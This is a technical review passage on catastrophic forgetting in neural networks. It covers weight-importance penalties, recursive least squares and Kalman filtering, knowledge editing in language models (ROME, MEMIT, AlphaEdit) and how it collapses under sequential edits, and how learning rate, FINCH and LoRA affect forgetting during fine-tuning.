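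Memory aware synapses (MAS) measures how much a change in each weight would alter the length of the network's output vector. It doesn't use the correct labels, so it still works when the error is zero. But it can give high importance to weights that produce a large negative score for some class. The network is very unlikely to choose such a class, and Liu and Chang argue that protecting those weights wastes capacity for new learning.

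*Sequential Learning in the Dense Associative Memory* (2024) ranks EWC as keeping the most information about earlier tasks, followed by SI, then MAS. EWC keeps a separate penalty for each task, while MAS adds the importance weights together. This ranking is a poor guide to performance, as MAS had higher final accuracy than EWC in nearly all of Liu and Chang's class-incremental tests.

### When weights have to move together

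EWC, SI and MAS give each weight its own penalty, which ignores how changes to different weights combine. Suppose the old input is $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and the weights are (1, 1), so the old output is 1.41. The new input (1, 0) should give 3 but gives 1. These are the two tasks from the first example of forgetting above, except that the old input has a different length.

The old output depends equally on both weights, so its curvature gives each an importance of ½. The correction with the smallest penalty is therefore the same as the LMS rule's. It raises the first weight by 2 and doubles the old output to 2.83, so the importance weights give no protection. A stronger EWC penalty would reduce the damage only by leaving more of the new error uncorrected.

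The harmless correction is still to raise the first weight by 2 and lower the second by 2. But a diagonal penalty is twice as large for this correction as for the harmful one, because it adds the squares of the two changes. The change in the old output depends on the sum of the changes themselves, which is zero.

The full curvature matrix contains the missing information. For a linear model with squared errors, each old input $x_i$ contributes the matrix $x_ix_i^{\top}$, whose off-diagonal entries record which weights act together. Recursive least squares keeps the inverse of the total,

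$$\Phi=\Big(\lambda I+\sum_i x_ix_i^{\top}\Big)^{-1},$$

where $\lambda$ is now a small positive number that makes the inverse exist, and $I$ is the identity matrix. It corrects an error $e$ on a new input $x$ by

$$\Delta=\frac{e}{1+x\cdot\Phi x}\,\Phi x ,$$

and then adds the new input to the matrix. There is a shortcut for updating $\Phi$ without inverting it again.

In the example, with $\lambda=0.01$, $\Phi x$ for the new input is (50.5, −49.5), nearly parallel to the harmless direction (1, −1). Starting from zero, the weights are (2.96, −0.94) after both examples. The old output is 1.43 instead of 1.41, and the new one is 2.96 instead of 3.

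The result is the same as training on both examples at once, with a small penalty on the size of the weights. This holds for any number of examples in any order, so for a linear model the matrix and the current weights can replace the old data completely. Peng and Vidal also show that giving the errors unlimited weight turns recursive least squares into the projection methods of the previous section.

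Unlike projection methods, recursive least squares can compromise between conflicting tasks. In Peng and Vidal's example, a model with one weight learns two tasks. The first is to output 4 for the input 2, which needs a weight of 2. The second is to output 1 for the input 1, which needs a weight of 1. With equal emphasis on both errors and no penalty on the weight, recursive least squares gives a weight of 1.8, while a projection method would stay at 2. But when the tasks need very different weights, a compromise may solve none of them well.

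### The Kalman filter

The Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking something that changes over time, allows the best weights to differ from task to task. It keeps an estimate of the current best weights and a full matrix describing the uncertainty in that estimate. A new example changes the weights most in the directions where that uncertainty is greatest. The correction has the same form as in recursive least squares, with the uncertainty matrix in place of $\Phi$ and the noise in the answers in place of the 1.

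Between tasks, the Kalman filter predicts how the best weights will change and adds uncertainty in case the prediction is wrong, which makes it learn faster from new data and rely less on old data. If it predicts no change and adds no uncertainty, it reduces to recursive least squares. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) applies the same Bayesian idea to nonlinear networks but keeps only the diagonal of the precision matrix.

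Peng and Vidal add a second step that works backwards from the latest task to revise the estimates for earlier ones. If the assumed relationship between tasks is correct and the noise is Gaussian, the expected squared error in the weights for an old task never rises as new data arrive. Learning a new task can therefore improve performance on old ones, but the method requires knowing how the tasks are related and calculates separate weights for each task.

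The main obstacle to both methods is memory. A network with a million weights would need a matrix with a trillion entries. Using a separate matrix for each layer reduces the memory needed, and engineers used recursive least squares this way around 1990 to speed up training. Orthogonal weight modification, one of the projection methods above, is a later version of this idea. Peng and Vidal note that there is no clear mathematical analysis of its forgetting in deep networks, and that the calculations are prone to numerical errors.

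Another option is to keep most of a trained network fixed and use the full matrix only for a linear classifier on top. Other methods approximate the matrix with less computation. For image-generating models, *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) represents it with a single direction. One direction would have been enough in the example with the old input $(1,1)/\sqrt2$.

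### Protecting old tasks through the network's activity

de Haan, Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning through Control Minimization*, try to gain the benefits of the full matrix while storing only its diagonal. Like LMD, their method, equilibrium Fisher control (EFC), finds suitable activity for the hidden units before it changes any weights. It measures the size of a change by the effort needed to steer that activity.

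Each unit receives a preservation signal calculated from the EWC penalty. The signal is strong when the current input uses important weights that have moved away from their old values. The unit also receives a learning signal that pushes the network towards the right answer. The exponential of the two signals' sum multiplies the unit's normal activity. For example, a preservation signal of 0.1 with no learning signal raises the activity by about 10.5%, while a learning signal of −0.1 would cancel that increase.

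EFC runs the network until its activity settles, to find the smallest learning signals that give the right answer. It then changes the weights so that the same answer will need smaller signals next time. Changes that conflict with old tasks need larger ones, so the method favours changes that conflict less. De Haan and colleagues argue that the resulting updates reflect how weights act together, because units influence one another while the activity settles. In their theory, for small steps near the old weights, each update is approximately the new task's gradient multiplied by the inverse of the full curvature matrix for the old tasks.

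They tested this on two Split MNIST tasks with a network small enough to calculate the full Fisher matrix. The diagonal's similarity to the full matrix was only about 0.09, where 1 is a perfect match. The error on the first task rose about as much with EFC as with a penalty based on the full matrix, and less than with ordinary EWC. This supports their theory, but only indirectly, because two methods can cause similar forgetting without using similar matrices.

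Accuracy on the first task fell less with EFC than with the full-matrix penalty. De Haan and colleagues suspect this is because a stored matrix describes the curvature at the old weights and becomes less accurate as the weights move.

On larger task-incremental tests, the benefits were small.

| Method | Split MNIST | Split CIFAR-10 | Split Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 98.1% | 95.5% | 28.0% |
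| EWC | 97.2% | 95.5% | 34.2% |
| Online EWC | 99.2% | 95.9% | 35.5% |
| SI | 97.5% | 92.6% | 35.5% |
| EFC | 98.3% | 96.2% | 37.2% |
| Rehearsal with 200 stored examples | 98.6% | 95.4% | 39.0% |
| Mixed training | 99.7% | 98.3% | 82.0% |

Online EWC keeps one running total of importance weights and gradually discounts older tasks. In the first two tests, plain training caused little forgetting, and neither EWC nor SI did better. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of photographs, every method that trained in sequence finished more than 40 points below mixed training. Both photograph tests used a frozen, pretrained network to extract features, so they measured forgetting only in the layers above it.

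EFC had a much larger advantage in class-incremental tests, though it still did worse than rehearsal. In the small two-task experiment, even a penalty based on the full Fisher matrix failed in this setting. De Haan and colleagues explain that a penalty pulls the weights in the same direction whatever the input, while the interference from new classes varies with the input. EFC's preservation signal depends on the input, so it can respond to this variation.

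EFC needs much more computation than backpropagation because the activity has to settle before every update. De Haan and colleagues say it does not scale well to larger networks and is sensitive to its additional settings. As in EWC, the diagonal it stores becomes outdated as the weights change.

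## Editing single facts in language models

Knowledge editing changes one fact in a trained language model and aims to leave everything else as it was. It tests the minimal disturbance principle directly, because the model has to learn a single statement while keeping all its other behaviour. The best-known methods first locate the weights that seem to hold the fact, then use a formula to calculate how to change them.

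### A layer as a memory

Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward module with two weight matrices. The first matrix, followed by a nonlinear function, turns the module's input into a vector $k$. The second matrix, $W$, turns $k$ into the module's output, $v=Wk$. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) treated $W$ as a linear memory that stores the value $v$ under the key $k$, much like the working memory of a delta-rule layer.

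"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" investigated where GPT-2 XL stores facts by giving it incomplete statements, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and adding noise to the embeddings of the subject's name. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single internal state to its original value, in layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points, mostly through the feed-forward modules.

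Their editing method, ROME (rank-one model editing), takes the key from that position. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME uses gradient descent to find a value that would make the model answer "Paris" if the module produced it. This step changes no weights. ROME then changes $W$ so that the key retrieves the new value, which is a linear problem like those in earlier sections.

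### Weighing the new fact against old keys

Let $e=v-Wk$ be the gap between the new value and what the memory currently returns. A change $\Delta$ to the matrix shifts the value under an old key $k_i$ by $\Delta k_i$. ROME stores the new value exactly and makes the total squared shift as small as possible:

$$\min_{\Delta}\ \sum_i|\Delta k_i|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Delta k=e .$$

Write $C=\sum_i k_ik_i^{\top}$. Each row $\delta$ of $\Delta$ then adds $\delta^{\top}C\delta$ to the sum. At the minimum, $C\delta$ must be parallel to $k$, since otherwise some adjustment at right angles to $k$ would lower the sum without affecting the new value. So $\delta$ is a multiple of $C^{-1}k$, and the constraint sets the multiple:

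$$\Delta=\frac{e\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}}{k^{\top}C^{-1}k}.$$

The matrix $C$ protects the old content because its inverse shrinks the change along directions that many old keys use. If $C$ were the identity matrix, the formula would be the LMS rule with $\alpha=1$. In the earlier example with nine old inputs at (1, 0) and one at (0, 1), the formula changes the weights by (−0.059, −0.706). This change is longer than the LMS change, but it lowers the average squared disturbance from 0.140 to 0.053. The protection holds only on average, though. The output for the lone (0, 1) input falls by 0.71, compared with 0.48 under the LMS rule, so the formula may disturb a fact more than the LMS rule does if the fact's key points in a rare direction.

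Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the method to thousands of facts at once. Their version, MEMIT, replaces the exact constraint with a second squared error. With the new keys as the columns of $K_1$ and their gaps as the columns of $R$, it solves

$$\min_{\Delta}\ \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,|\Delta k_{\text{old}}|^2+|\Delta K_1-R|^2 .$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\Delta\,(C_0+K_1K_1^{\top})=RK_1^{\top}$, and therefore

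$$\Delta=RK_1^{\top}\,(C_0+K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1},\qquad C_0=\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[k_{\text{old}}k_{\text{old}}^{\top}].$$

The term $C_0$ protects what the model has already stored. The keys from its original training are unknown, so Meng and colleagues estimate the average in $C_0$ from a sample of text. They typically set $\lambda$ to 15,000, which weighs each new fact against 15,000 average old keys. For a single new fact, the formula is the recursive least squares correction of the previous section. MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers, six in GPT-J, to keep the change to each matrix small.

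*AlphaEdit*, by Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), replaces the average with a projection. They collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and build a matrix $P$ that removes from an edit every direction those keys use. With $K_p$ for the keys of facts edited earlier, the method solves

$$\min_{\Delta}\ |\Delta PK_1-R|^2+|\Delta P|^2+|\Delta PK_p|^2$$

and adds $\Delta P$ to the weights. The old keys should then retrieve exactly what they did before. In practice, 100,000 keys leave almost no direction completely unused, so Fang and colleagues treat a direction as free if its eigenvalue in $K_0K_0^{\top}$, where $K_0$ holds the old keys, is at most 0.01. Earlier edits get only a penalty, the last term, and no projection.

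### Scoring an edit

Suppose an edit changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to baseball. Researchers usually report three scores:

- Success: the model now prefers "baseball" after "Michael Jordan plays the sport of".
- Generalisation: it also prefers "baseball" when the question is "What sport does Michael Jordan play professionally?"
- Specificity, or locality: it still prefers "basketball" when asked what Kobe Bryant plays.

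CounterFact, the test set that Meng and colleagues built for ROME, contains 21,919 false statements to insert. Its scores compare only the probabilities of the old and new answers. A model that had lost all relevant knowledge would therefore get about 50% on each score, so 50% is a sign of collapse rather than partial success.

The ROME paper's results for single edits to GPT-2 XL show how much the direction of a change matters.

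| Method | Success | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a cap on each weight's change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Limiting how much the weights could change protected related facts, but the model often failed to give the new fact when the prompt was reworded. ROME, which takes into account the keys already stored, did better on both.

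### Thousands of edits in sequence

Facts change continually, so a useful editing method has to work repeatedly on the same model. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, applied ROME to one fact after another. At first almost every edit succeeded, but the model slowly got worse at recalling earlier edits and related facts, and at general language tasks. Then, somewhere between 100 and 1,000 edits, a single edit made the model lose nearly all the earlier edits and its ability to do the general tasks.

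AlphaEdit delays the loss of general ability caused by repeated editing. Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100. AlphaEdit scored 98.9% for success and 67.9% for specificity, compared with 65.7% and 51.6% for MEMIT. General ability held steady through 3,000 edits with AlphaEdit but was approaching zero by 2,000 with the older methods.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed these editing scores and then continued to 10,000 edits.

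| Edits to Llama 3 8B with AlphaEdit | Success | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| 2,000 | 99.3% | 93.4% | 69.0% |
| 5,000 | 49.0% | 49.7% | 49.5% |
| 10,000 | 69.4% | 60.8% | 52.9% |

By 5,000 edits, the scores were about what a coin flip would give. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the model's score fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 by 10,000 edits, mostly after 5,000 to 7,000. The partial recovery in the last row is hard to explain. GPT-J recovered even more, from 48% success to 98%, and Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether this is real or an artefact of the evaluation. Even at 2,000 edits, specificity had dropped by 20 points, so the projection did not keep related facts intact. The method also failed on two newer models, Phi-3 and Gemma-2, possibly because their layers are built differently.

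Batch size matters when comparing these limits, because 3,000 edits in batches of 100 change the weights only 30 times. When Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) edited one fact at a time in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, both MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed on Llama 3 8B after about 2,000 edits. When they applied 10,000 edits as one batch, the model kept both the new facts and its general ability.

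### Do small edits stay small together?

A single ROME edit lowers GPT-J's specificity only slightly, from 83.0% to 78.9%, but after 10,000 edits in sequence, Meng and colleagues measured about 50% on all three scores. Liu and colleagues found that the same edits did little harm when made as a batch, so the number of facts alone doesn't explain the damage.

After $T$ edits, the value under an old key has shifted by the sum of the shifts from each edit. If these point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel, and the sum is typically about $\sqrt{T}$ times as long as a single shift. If they all point the same way, it is $T$ times as long. For 1,000 edits, the sum is about 32 times as long in the first case and 1,000 times as long in the second.

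In the 2024 study by Gupta and colleagues, a normal edit moved the layer by a normalised distance of 8.2 × 10⁻⁷, and a disabling edit moved it by 3.3 × 10⁻⁴. It would take about 400 normal edits in the same direction to move the weights as far as one disabling edit, or about 170,000 in unrelated directions. The sudden collapses came from single large edits, and ROME's original code computed its keys inconsistently, but the slow decline beforehand came from edits of normal size.

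Later measurements show that the edits don't even stay small. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, made 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100. The norm (overall length) of the edited matrices grew more than tenfold with MEMIT and doubled with AlphaEdit. A tenfold increase requires a total change at least nine times the original norm, so the 100 updates must average at least 9% of that norm each. In a longer run described in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026), the norm rose from 106 to 20,947 without protection.

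Such growth can be self-reinforcing, because larger weights can produce larger gaps for the next edit to correct. For the simplest update, with $C$ equal to the identity, *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) predicts that the squared norm grows exponentially, and its measurements match this prediction.

Gupta and colleagues argue that edits succeed partly because the edited matrices grow. A larger matrix gives the edited layers more influence over the final answer, which makes the new fact more likely to be produced but obscures information from other layers. The editing methods also make the model too confident in the new facts. The unedited Llama 3 8B gave facts it had learned in training an average probability of 0.49, while AlphaEdit gave edited facts 0.75 and a batch version of ROME gave them 0.99. Stopping the search for the new value as soon as the right answer became the most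 likely one raised AlphaEdit's success after 10,000 edits from 72.7% to 88.4%, and specificity from 52.9% to 56.5%. Like the passive-aggressive rule, this corrects an error only as far as necessary. Early stopping combined with a penalty on the norm allowed 10,000 edits without loss on general benchmarks.

Liu and colleagues remove the difference between sequential and batch editing altogether. They calculate every key and target value with the original model, keep a running total $A$ of the old and newly edited keys' products $kk^{\top}$ (with a weight for each group), and correct only the gap that earlier edits have left:

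$$W_{\text{new}}=W+\lambda_1\,(v-Wk)\,k^{\top}A^{-1},$$

where $A$ already includes the new key and $\lambda_1$ is the weight on new facts. This is recursive least squares again, so after each edit the weights equal those from a single batch of all the edits so far. If keys and gaps stay bounded, the worst-case growth of the norm is linear in the number of edits for methods that ignore earlier edits, logarithmic for those that penalise disturbing them, and bounded by a constant for this one. The equivalence is exact when the method edits one layer, or several layers with independent objectives.

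On Qwen3-8B, edit success was still 91.3% after 10,000 single edits, while MMLU accuracy fell from 72.5% after the first 1,000 edits to 70.5% after all 10,000. Locality on CounterFact was poor throughout, falling from 11.3% to 8.8% over the same range, so the steady MMLU scores don't show that related facts survived.

*More Edits, More Stable* (2026) studies editors that share a normalisation step and finds that early edits make later ones more stable. Its theory is that successive updates become nearly perpendicular to one another, which makes small changes add up slowly.

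### When the model answers freely

All the success rates so far come from tests that help the model. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, instead asked edited models ordinary questions and let them write their own answers. After a single edit, six methods averaged 38.5% on questions that Llama 2 had previously got wrong, compared with roughly 96% reported in earlier work. Scores ranged from 1.2% for one method to 58.5% for ROME and 61.1% for a form of fine-tuning.

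They then changed the test one step at a time on Llama 3 8B, with 3,000 questions.

| Cumulative change to the test | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 98.5% | 96.5% |
| Add task instructions to the question | 93.0% | 90.7% |
| Stop supplying the correct earlier tokens | 85.1% | 78.6% |
| Judge the whole answer, not the share of matching tokens | 78.3% | 70.4% |
| Let the model decide when to stop | 55.6% | 52.9% |

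The usual test of an edit uses teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct earlier tokens at each step, so one mistake cannot lead to another. The test also cuts the answer off at the length of the correct one. This hides much of the damage, since an edited model might give the right name and then repeat it endlessly, or answer "April 1st" and continue "ends at noon on April 2nd". The original CounterFact scores are even more lenient, because they don't require the model to produce an answer.

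Sequential editing did far worse when models answered freely. After 1,000 single edits with either MEMIT or a corrected version of ROME, none of the three models answered more than 0.2% of the edited questions correctly. Applying all 1,000 edits as one batch helped MEMIT, but no method or batch size reached 30% on Llama 3 8B. Fine-tuning with single edits averaged 40.5% across the three models but failed to preserve most unrelated answers. GRACE, which stores edits in an external module, preserved every unrelated answer, but models edited with it answered at most 2.2% of the edited questions correctly.

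Later work has narrowed the gap but not closed it. *EtCon* (2025) follows each edit with training on answers the model generates itself. It averaged 44–57% under free answering, well ahead of the next best method in most tests, but its locality was only 24–34%. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) also tests free answering, because teacher forcing overstates how usable edits are. Suresh and Hariharan reproduced the original paper's probability scores for AlphaEdit, but the edited models' free text was often incoherent. They could not rule out a fault in the code.

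A correct answer may also reflect a shortcut. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) tested edited models on negated questions, for which the edited answer was wrong, and found that they often gave it anyway. This suggests that the edit had tied the answer to the subject's name regardless of the question's meaning.

Simpler approaches handled large numbers of real updates better than specialised editors did. In *WikiBigEdit* (2025), looking facts up in an external store and adding them to the prompt far outperformed editing, though each answer took more computation. Ordinary fine-tuning with low-rank adaptation, followed by averaging the old and new weights, also beat the editors with the same computation per answer.

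## Learning rate, low-rank and sparse updates in fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains an existing model further on fixed example answers. Developers can limit how much the model changes by taking smaller steps, training fewer weights or restricting the form of the updates. Any such limit may reduce forgetting only because the model learns less.

### Why the learning rate changes where training ends

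In a linear model trained on one task, the learning rate (the step size) affects only how long training takes, because any rate low enough to converge leads to the same solution, the one nearest the starting weights.

In a network with several layers, weights multiply one another, so the point where training ends depends on the learning rate. Suppose a model's output on a new task is the product of its two weights, $uv$, and should be 1. Its output on an old task is $u$ and should be 2. Training starts at $(u, v) = (2, 0)$ and follows the gradient of half the squared error on the new task. A step with learning rate $\eta$ and starting error $e$ multiplies $u^2-v^2$ by $1-\eta^2e^2$.

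With tiny steps, this difference hardly changes during training, and the weights end near (2.06, 0.49). With a learning rate of 0.4, it shrinks from 4 to about 3.06, and the weights end near (1.83, 0.55). Both pairs give the right answer on the new task, but the old answer is wrong by 0.06 in the first case and 0.17 in the second. Ruiz de Angulo and Torras found in 1995 that lower learning rates left the weights nearer their starting values and did less damage.

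Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, looked for the same effect in language models. They fine-tuned four models of about a billion weights (OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3) on examples of helpful conversation, using a range of constant learning rates, until the models overfitted. During training, they measured accuracy on six multiple-choice tests of general ability. At any given training loss, models trained at higher rates scored lower on these tests, so the models trained at lower rates did not forget less merely because they fit the new examples less closely. However, equal training loss doesn't guarantee equal performance on unseen examples, and they give no advice on how to balance that performance against retaining old abilities.

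Rofin and colleagues also measured feature drift, as the average angle between the main directions of activity inside the original and fine-tuned models. They again compared models at equal training loss and found more drift at higher learning rates. Most of the difference between rates arose early in training.

Their explanation is that as a single step gets longer, the features turn roughly in proportion, but each extra bit of length lowers the loss by less. Suppose a step of length $s$ turns the features by $s$ and lowers the loss by $s-s^2/2$. A step of length 1 lowers the loss by 0.5, so the features turn 2 units per unit of loss reduction. A step of length 0.1 lowers it by 0.095, so they turn only about 1.05 units per unit of loss reduction. Many short steps can therefore reach the same loss with about half the drift, provided that successive turns add up in much the same way at both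 learning rates.

### Sharpness and catastrophic overtraining

In this example, $s^2/2$ comes from the curvature of the loss. If the curvature were 50% larger, the long step would lower the loss by only 0.25, and the cost would double to 4. A more curved loss therefore has much the same effect as a higher learning rate.

Sharpness is the greatest curvature of the loss in any direction, or the largest eigenvalue of its matrix of second derivatives. It also limits the learning rate $\eta$. Near a minimum with curvature $h$, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance to the minimum by $1-\eta h$, so training becomes unstable once $h$ exceeds $2/\eta$. In many networks, sharpness rises during training to about this limit and then stays near it. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining (the first, long phase of training on general text), which raises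 the limit on sharpness.

Rofin and colleagues used this to explain catastrophic overtraining, in which a model pretrained for longer is better before fine-tuning but can be worse after it. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) had identified the problem, and its theory implies that it may be unavoidable when pretraining and fine-tuning are badly matched, even if the fine-tuning is regularised.

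Exact sharpness takes too much computation to measure in large models, so Rofin and colleagues added a little random noise to the weights and measured how far the predictions moved. They did this for successive checkpoints of five models. Two, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, had trained at a constant learning rate for most of pretraining, followed by a final decay. Their sharpness stayed flat during the constant phase and rose steeply during the decay. When SmolLM3 checkpoints received the same 500 steps of fine-tuning, forgetting and feature drift also jumped once the decay began. This suggests that the falling learning rate, more than the amount of text, makes overtrained models fragile.

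Rofin and colleagues tested this directly but did not confirm it. They continued SmolLM3's pretraining for 2,000 steps from a late checkpoint, once at a constant learning rate and once with the rate falling to zero over the second half. Sharpness followed nearly the same course in both runs and, if anything, fell slightly. They suspect that the run was too short or that the different training text interfered, and they do not claim to have shown causation.

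### Small fixed rates and the FINCH schedule

In *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) recommended fine-tuning with a small learning rate. They reported that smaller rates greatly reduced the loss of general ability, while performance on the specialised task was comparable to that with larger rates. They also proposed a method that gives less weight to tokens to which the model assigns low probability.

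Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) object in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* that a model has to learn improbable tokens if the task consists of new names, facts or vocabulary. They found that a small fixed learning rate severely harmed learning on such a task. Their alternative, FINCH, lowers the learning rate only while the loss is high.

The rule comes from a bound on how much one step can raise the loss on old data. For the usual loss $L$, the gradient is proportional to the difference between the predicted and target probabilities, and the size of that difference is at most $\sqrt{2L}$. A gradient step therefore has a length of at most a constant times $\eta\sqrt{L}$. If the network's derivatives are bounded, the old loss can rise by at most

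$$C_1\,\eta\sqrt{L}+C_2\,\eta^2L .$$

To keep the main term constant, FINCH sets

$$\eta=\min\!\left(\frac{\eta_{\text{base}}}{\sqrt{\bar L+\varepsilon}},\ \eta_{\max}\right),$$

where $\bar L$ is a running average of recent losses and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. If the loss falls from 4 to 0.25, the learning rate rises fourfold, unless it reaches the cap first.

Prashant and colleagues tested FINCH on facts about 200 invented authors, undergraduate chemistry questions and instructions in Galician, a language with little pretraining text. The table gives the score on the new task, followed in brackets by the average change, in points, on four tests of general ability. For Galician, a language model scored the answers by comparing the quality of their Galician with that of the original model's answers.

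| New task and model | Before training | Standard fine-tuning | Small fixed rate | FINCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New facts, Qwen3-4B | 53.5 | 83.5 (−9.6) | 65.8 (−1.5) | 83.3 (+0.1) |
| New facts, Llama 3 8B | 52.8 | 83.3 (−9.0) | 69.5 (−1.4) | 84.3 (−1.2) |
| Chemistry, Qwen3-4B | 29.2 | 62.5 (−10.9) | 56.7 (+0.6) | 65.0 (−1.6) |
| Chemistry, Llama 3 8B | 38.3 | 55.8 (−9.6) | 51.7 (−0.1) | 56.7 (+1.7) |
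| Galician, Qwen3-4B | 50.0 | 89.0 (−14.3) | 77.5 (−0.7) | 90.0 (−2.4) |
| Galician, Llama 3 8B | 50.0 | 97.0 (−8.5) | 94.0 (−1.8) | 98.5 (−0.5) |

FINCH learned about as much as standard fine-tuning in every row and forgot far less. Its losses over the six rows totalled 3.9 points, compared with 61.9 for standard fine-tuning. The small fixed learning rate forgot almost as little, losing 4.9 points, but it achieved only 41% and 55% of the standard gain on the new facts and 71–94% on the other tasks.

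The comparison puts the small learning rate at a slight disadvantage. Prashant and colleagues chose the largest rate that limited forgetting to under two points on validation data, but tuned standard fine-tuning for the best score on the new task. They also trained for at most five passes through the data, so a run at the small rate may not have finished learning.

The bound also assumes plain gradient descent, in which a high loss can produce a long step, but the experiments used AdamW. AdamW largely cancels the overall size of the gradient, so its steps are not especially long when the loss is high. FINCH may work mainly because it shortens the first steps, during which Rofin and colleagues saw features drift fastest.

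Capping the size of the gradient was much less useful. On the new facts with Qwen3-4B, tightening the cap a hundredfold reduced forgetting only from 9.6 points to 8.3. A cap tight enough to halve forgetting lowered the new-task score to 58.5%, barely above its starting value.

FINCH also protected some abilities outside the four main tests. After learning the new facts with standard fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B scored 13.9 points lower on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. With FINCH, it scored only 2.6 points lower. Even with FINCH, the model's stated confidence matched its accuracy noticeably less well than before.

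### Choosing the rate for retention as well as learning

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) argue in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* that much of the reported forgetting comes from developers choosing settings by new-task performance alone. They mainly dispute the claim that avoiding forgetting requires training on the model's own answers. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B with two passes through the data at many combinations of learning rate and batch size (the number of examples averaged in each step), and tested nine kinds of ability the model had before fine-tuning.

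On a tool-use task, a run with a lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.03 points below the best run on the new task but kept 9.27 points more of the older abilities. On the chemistry task that Prashant and colleagues also used, the run with the best balance gained 34.6 points on chemistry and lost 1.4 on older abilities. The run with the highest chemistry score gained 2.2 points more but also lost 7.1 more. So on these two tasks, a small fixed rate reduced forgetting with nearly equal new-task performance.

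On questions from the American bar exam, the best balance was a gain of 23.3 points with a loss of 9.9. When the loss was limited to 3 points, the largest gain was 7.3. Forgetting fell mainly because the model learned less, and no setting of plain fine-tuning avoided this trade-off.

Smaller batches helped at low learning rates because they fit more steps into the same number of passes through the data. They matched or improved on the gain from larger batches without adding to the forgetting. A third pass helped only slightly and did not make up for a learning rate that was too low.

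Joshi and colleagues looked for a warning sign of catastrophic forgetting that would not require testing old abilities. They measured how far the weights had moved with three distance measures, in both absolute and relative terms. None of these noticeably separated the runs that forgot catastrophically from those that did not. In large models, a small change to the weights did not indicate how much old behaviour survived, even when all runs used the same method and differed only in their settings.

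### Low-rank adaptation

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) replaces a layer's weight matrix $W$ with $W+BA$ and trains only $A$ and $B$. The matrix $A$ reduces the layer's input to $r$ numbers, where $r$ is the rank, and $B$ turns these into a change in the output. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and a rank of 8, LoRA trains about 65,500 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

An input orthogonal to every row of $A$ produces the same output as before. But a low-rank update can still do harm. The LMS correction to a matrix for a single example has rank one, yet it changes the output for every old input that isn't orthogonal to the new one. A rank-one update can also be arbitrarily large.

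*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on code and mathematics. After further training on 20 billion tokens of code, average accuracy on older abilities was 0.617 with LoRA at rank 256 and 0.545 with full fine-tuning. After training on code instructions, it was 0.509 with LoRA at rank 64 and 0.414 with full fine-tuning. After further training on mathematical text, the two methods scored nearly the same, 0.616 with LoRA and 0.613 with full fine-tuning. As the title suggests, LoRA may forget less partly because it learns less.

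*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) compares models that fit the new task equally well and finds that LoRA forgot less on every task. This advantage depends on the learning rate, however. When RoBERTa-base, a small language model, learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, LoRA at large learning rates forgot more than full fine-tuning. At those rates, its updates had added many strong new directions to the weight matrices.

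The difference can be very large over a long sequence of tasks. In *GeRe*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on 15 language tasks in turn, without rehearsal.

| | MMLU (general knowledge) | Average accuracy on the 15 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66.5% | – |
| Full fine-tuning in sequence | 38.3% | 37.5% |
| LoRA in sequence | 55.8% | 73.4% |
| Full fine-tuning on all tasks mixed | – | 81.0% |
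| LoRA on all tasks mixed | – | 80.3% |

LoRA trained only 0.042% of the weights but learned the mixed tasks almost as well as full fine-tuning, so learning less can't explain most of its advantage here. The low rank may not explain all of it either, because the learning rates and numbers of passes differed between the two methods. Full fine-tuning used a rate of 0.000003, lower than any that Prashant and colleagues tried, yet it forgot badly over 15 tasks with 15 passes each. A variant that pushes successive LoRA updates towards right angles to one another barely improved on plain LoRA, with 55.9% and 73.7%.

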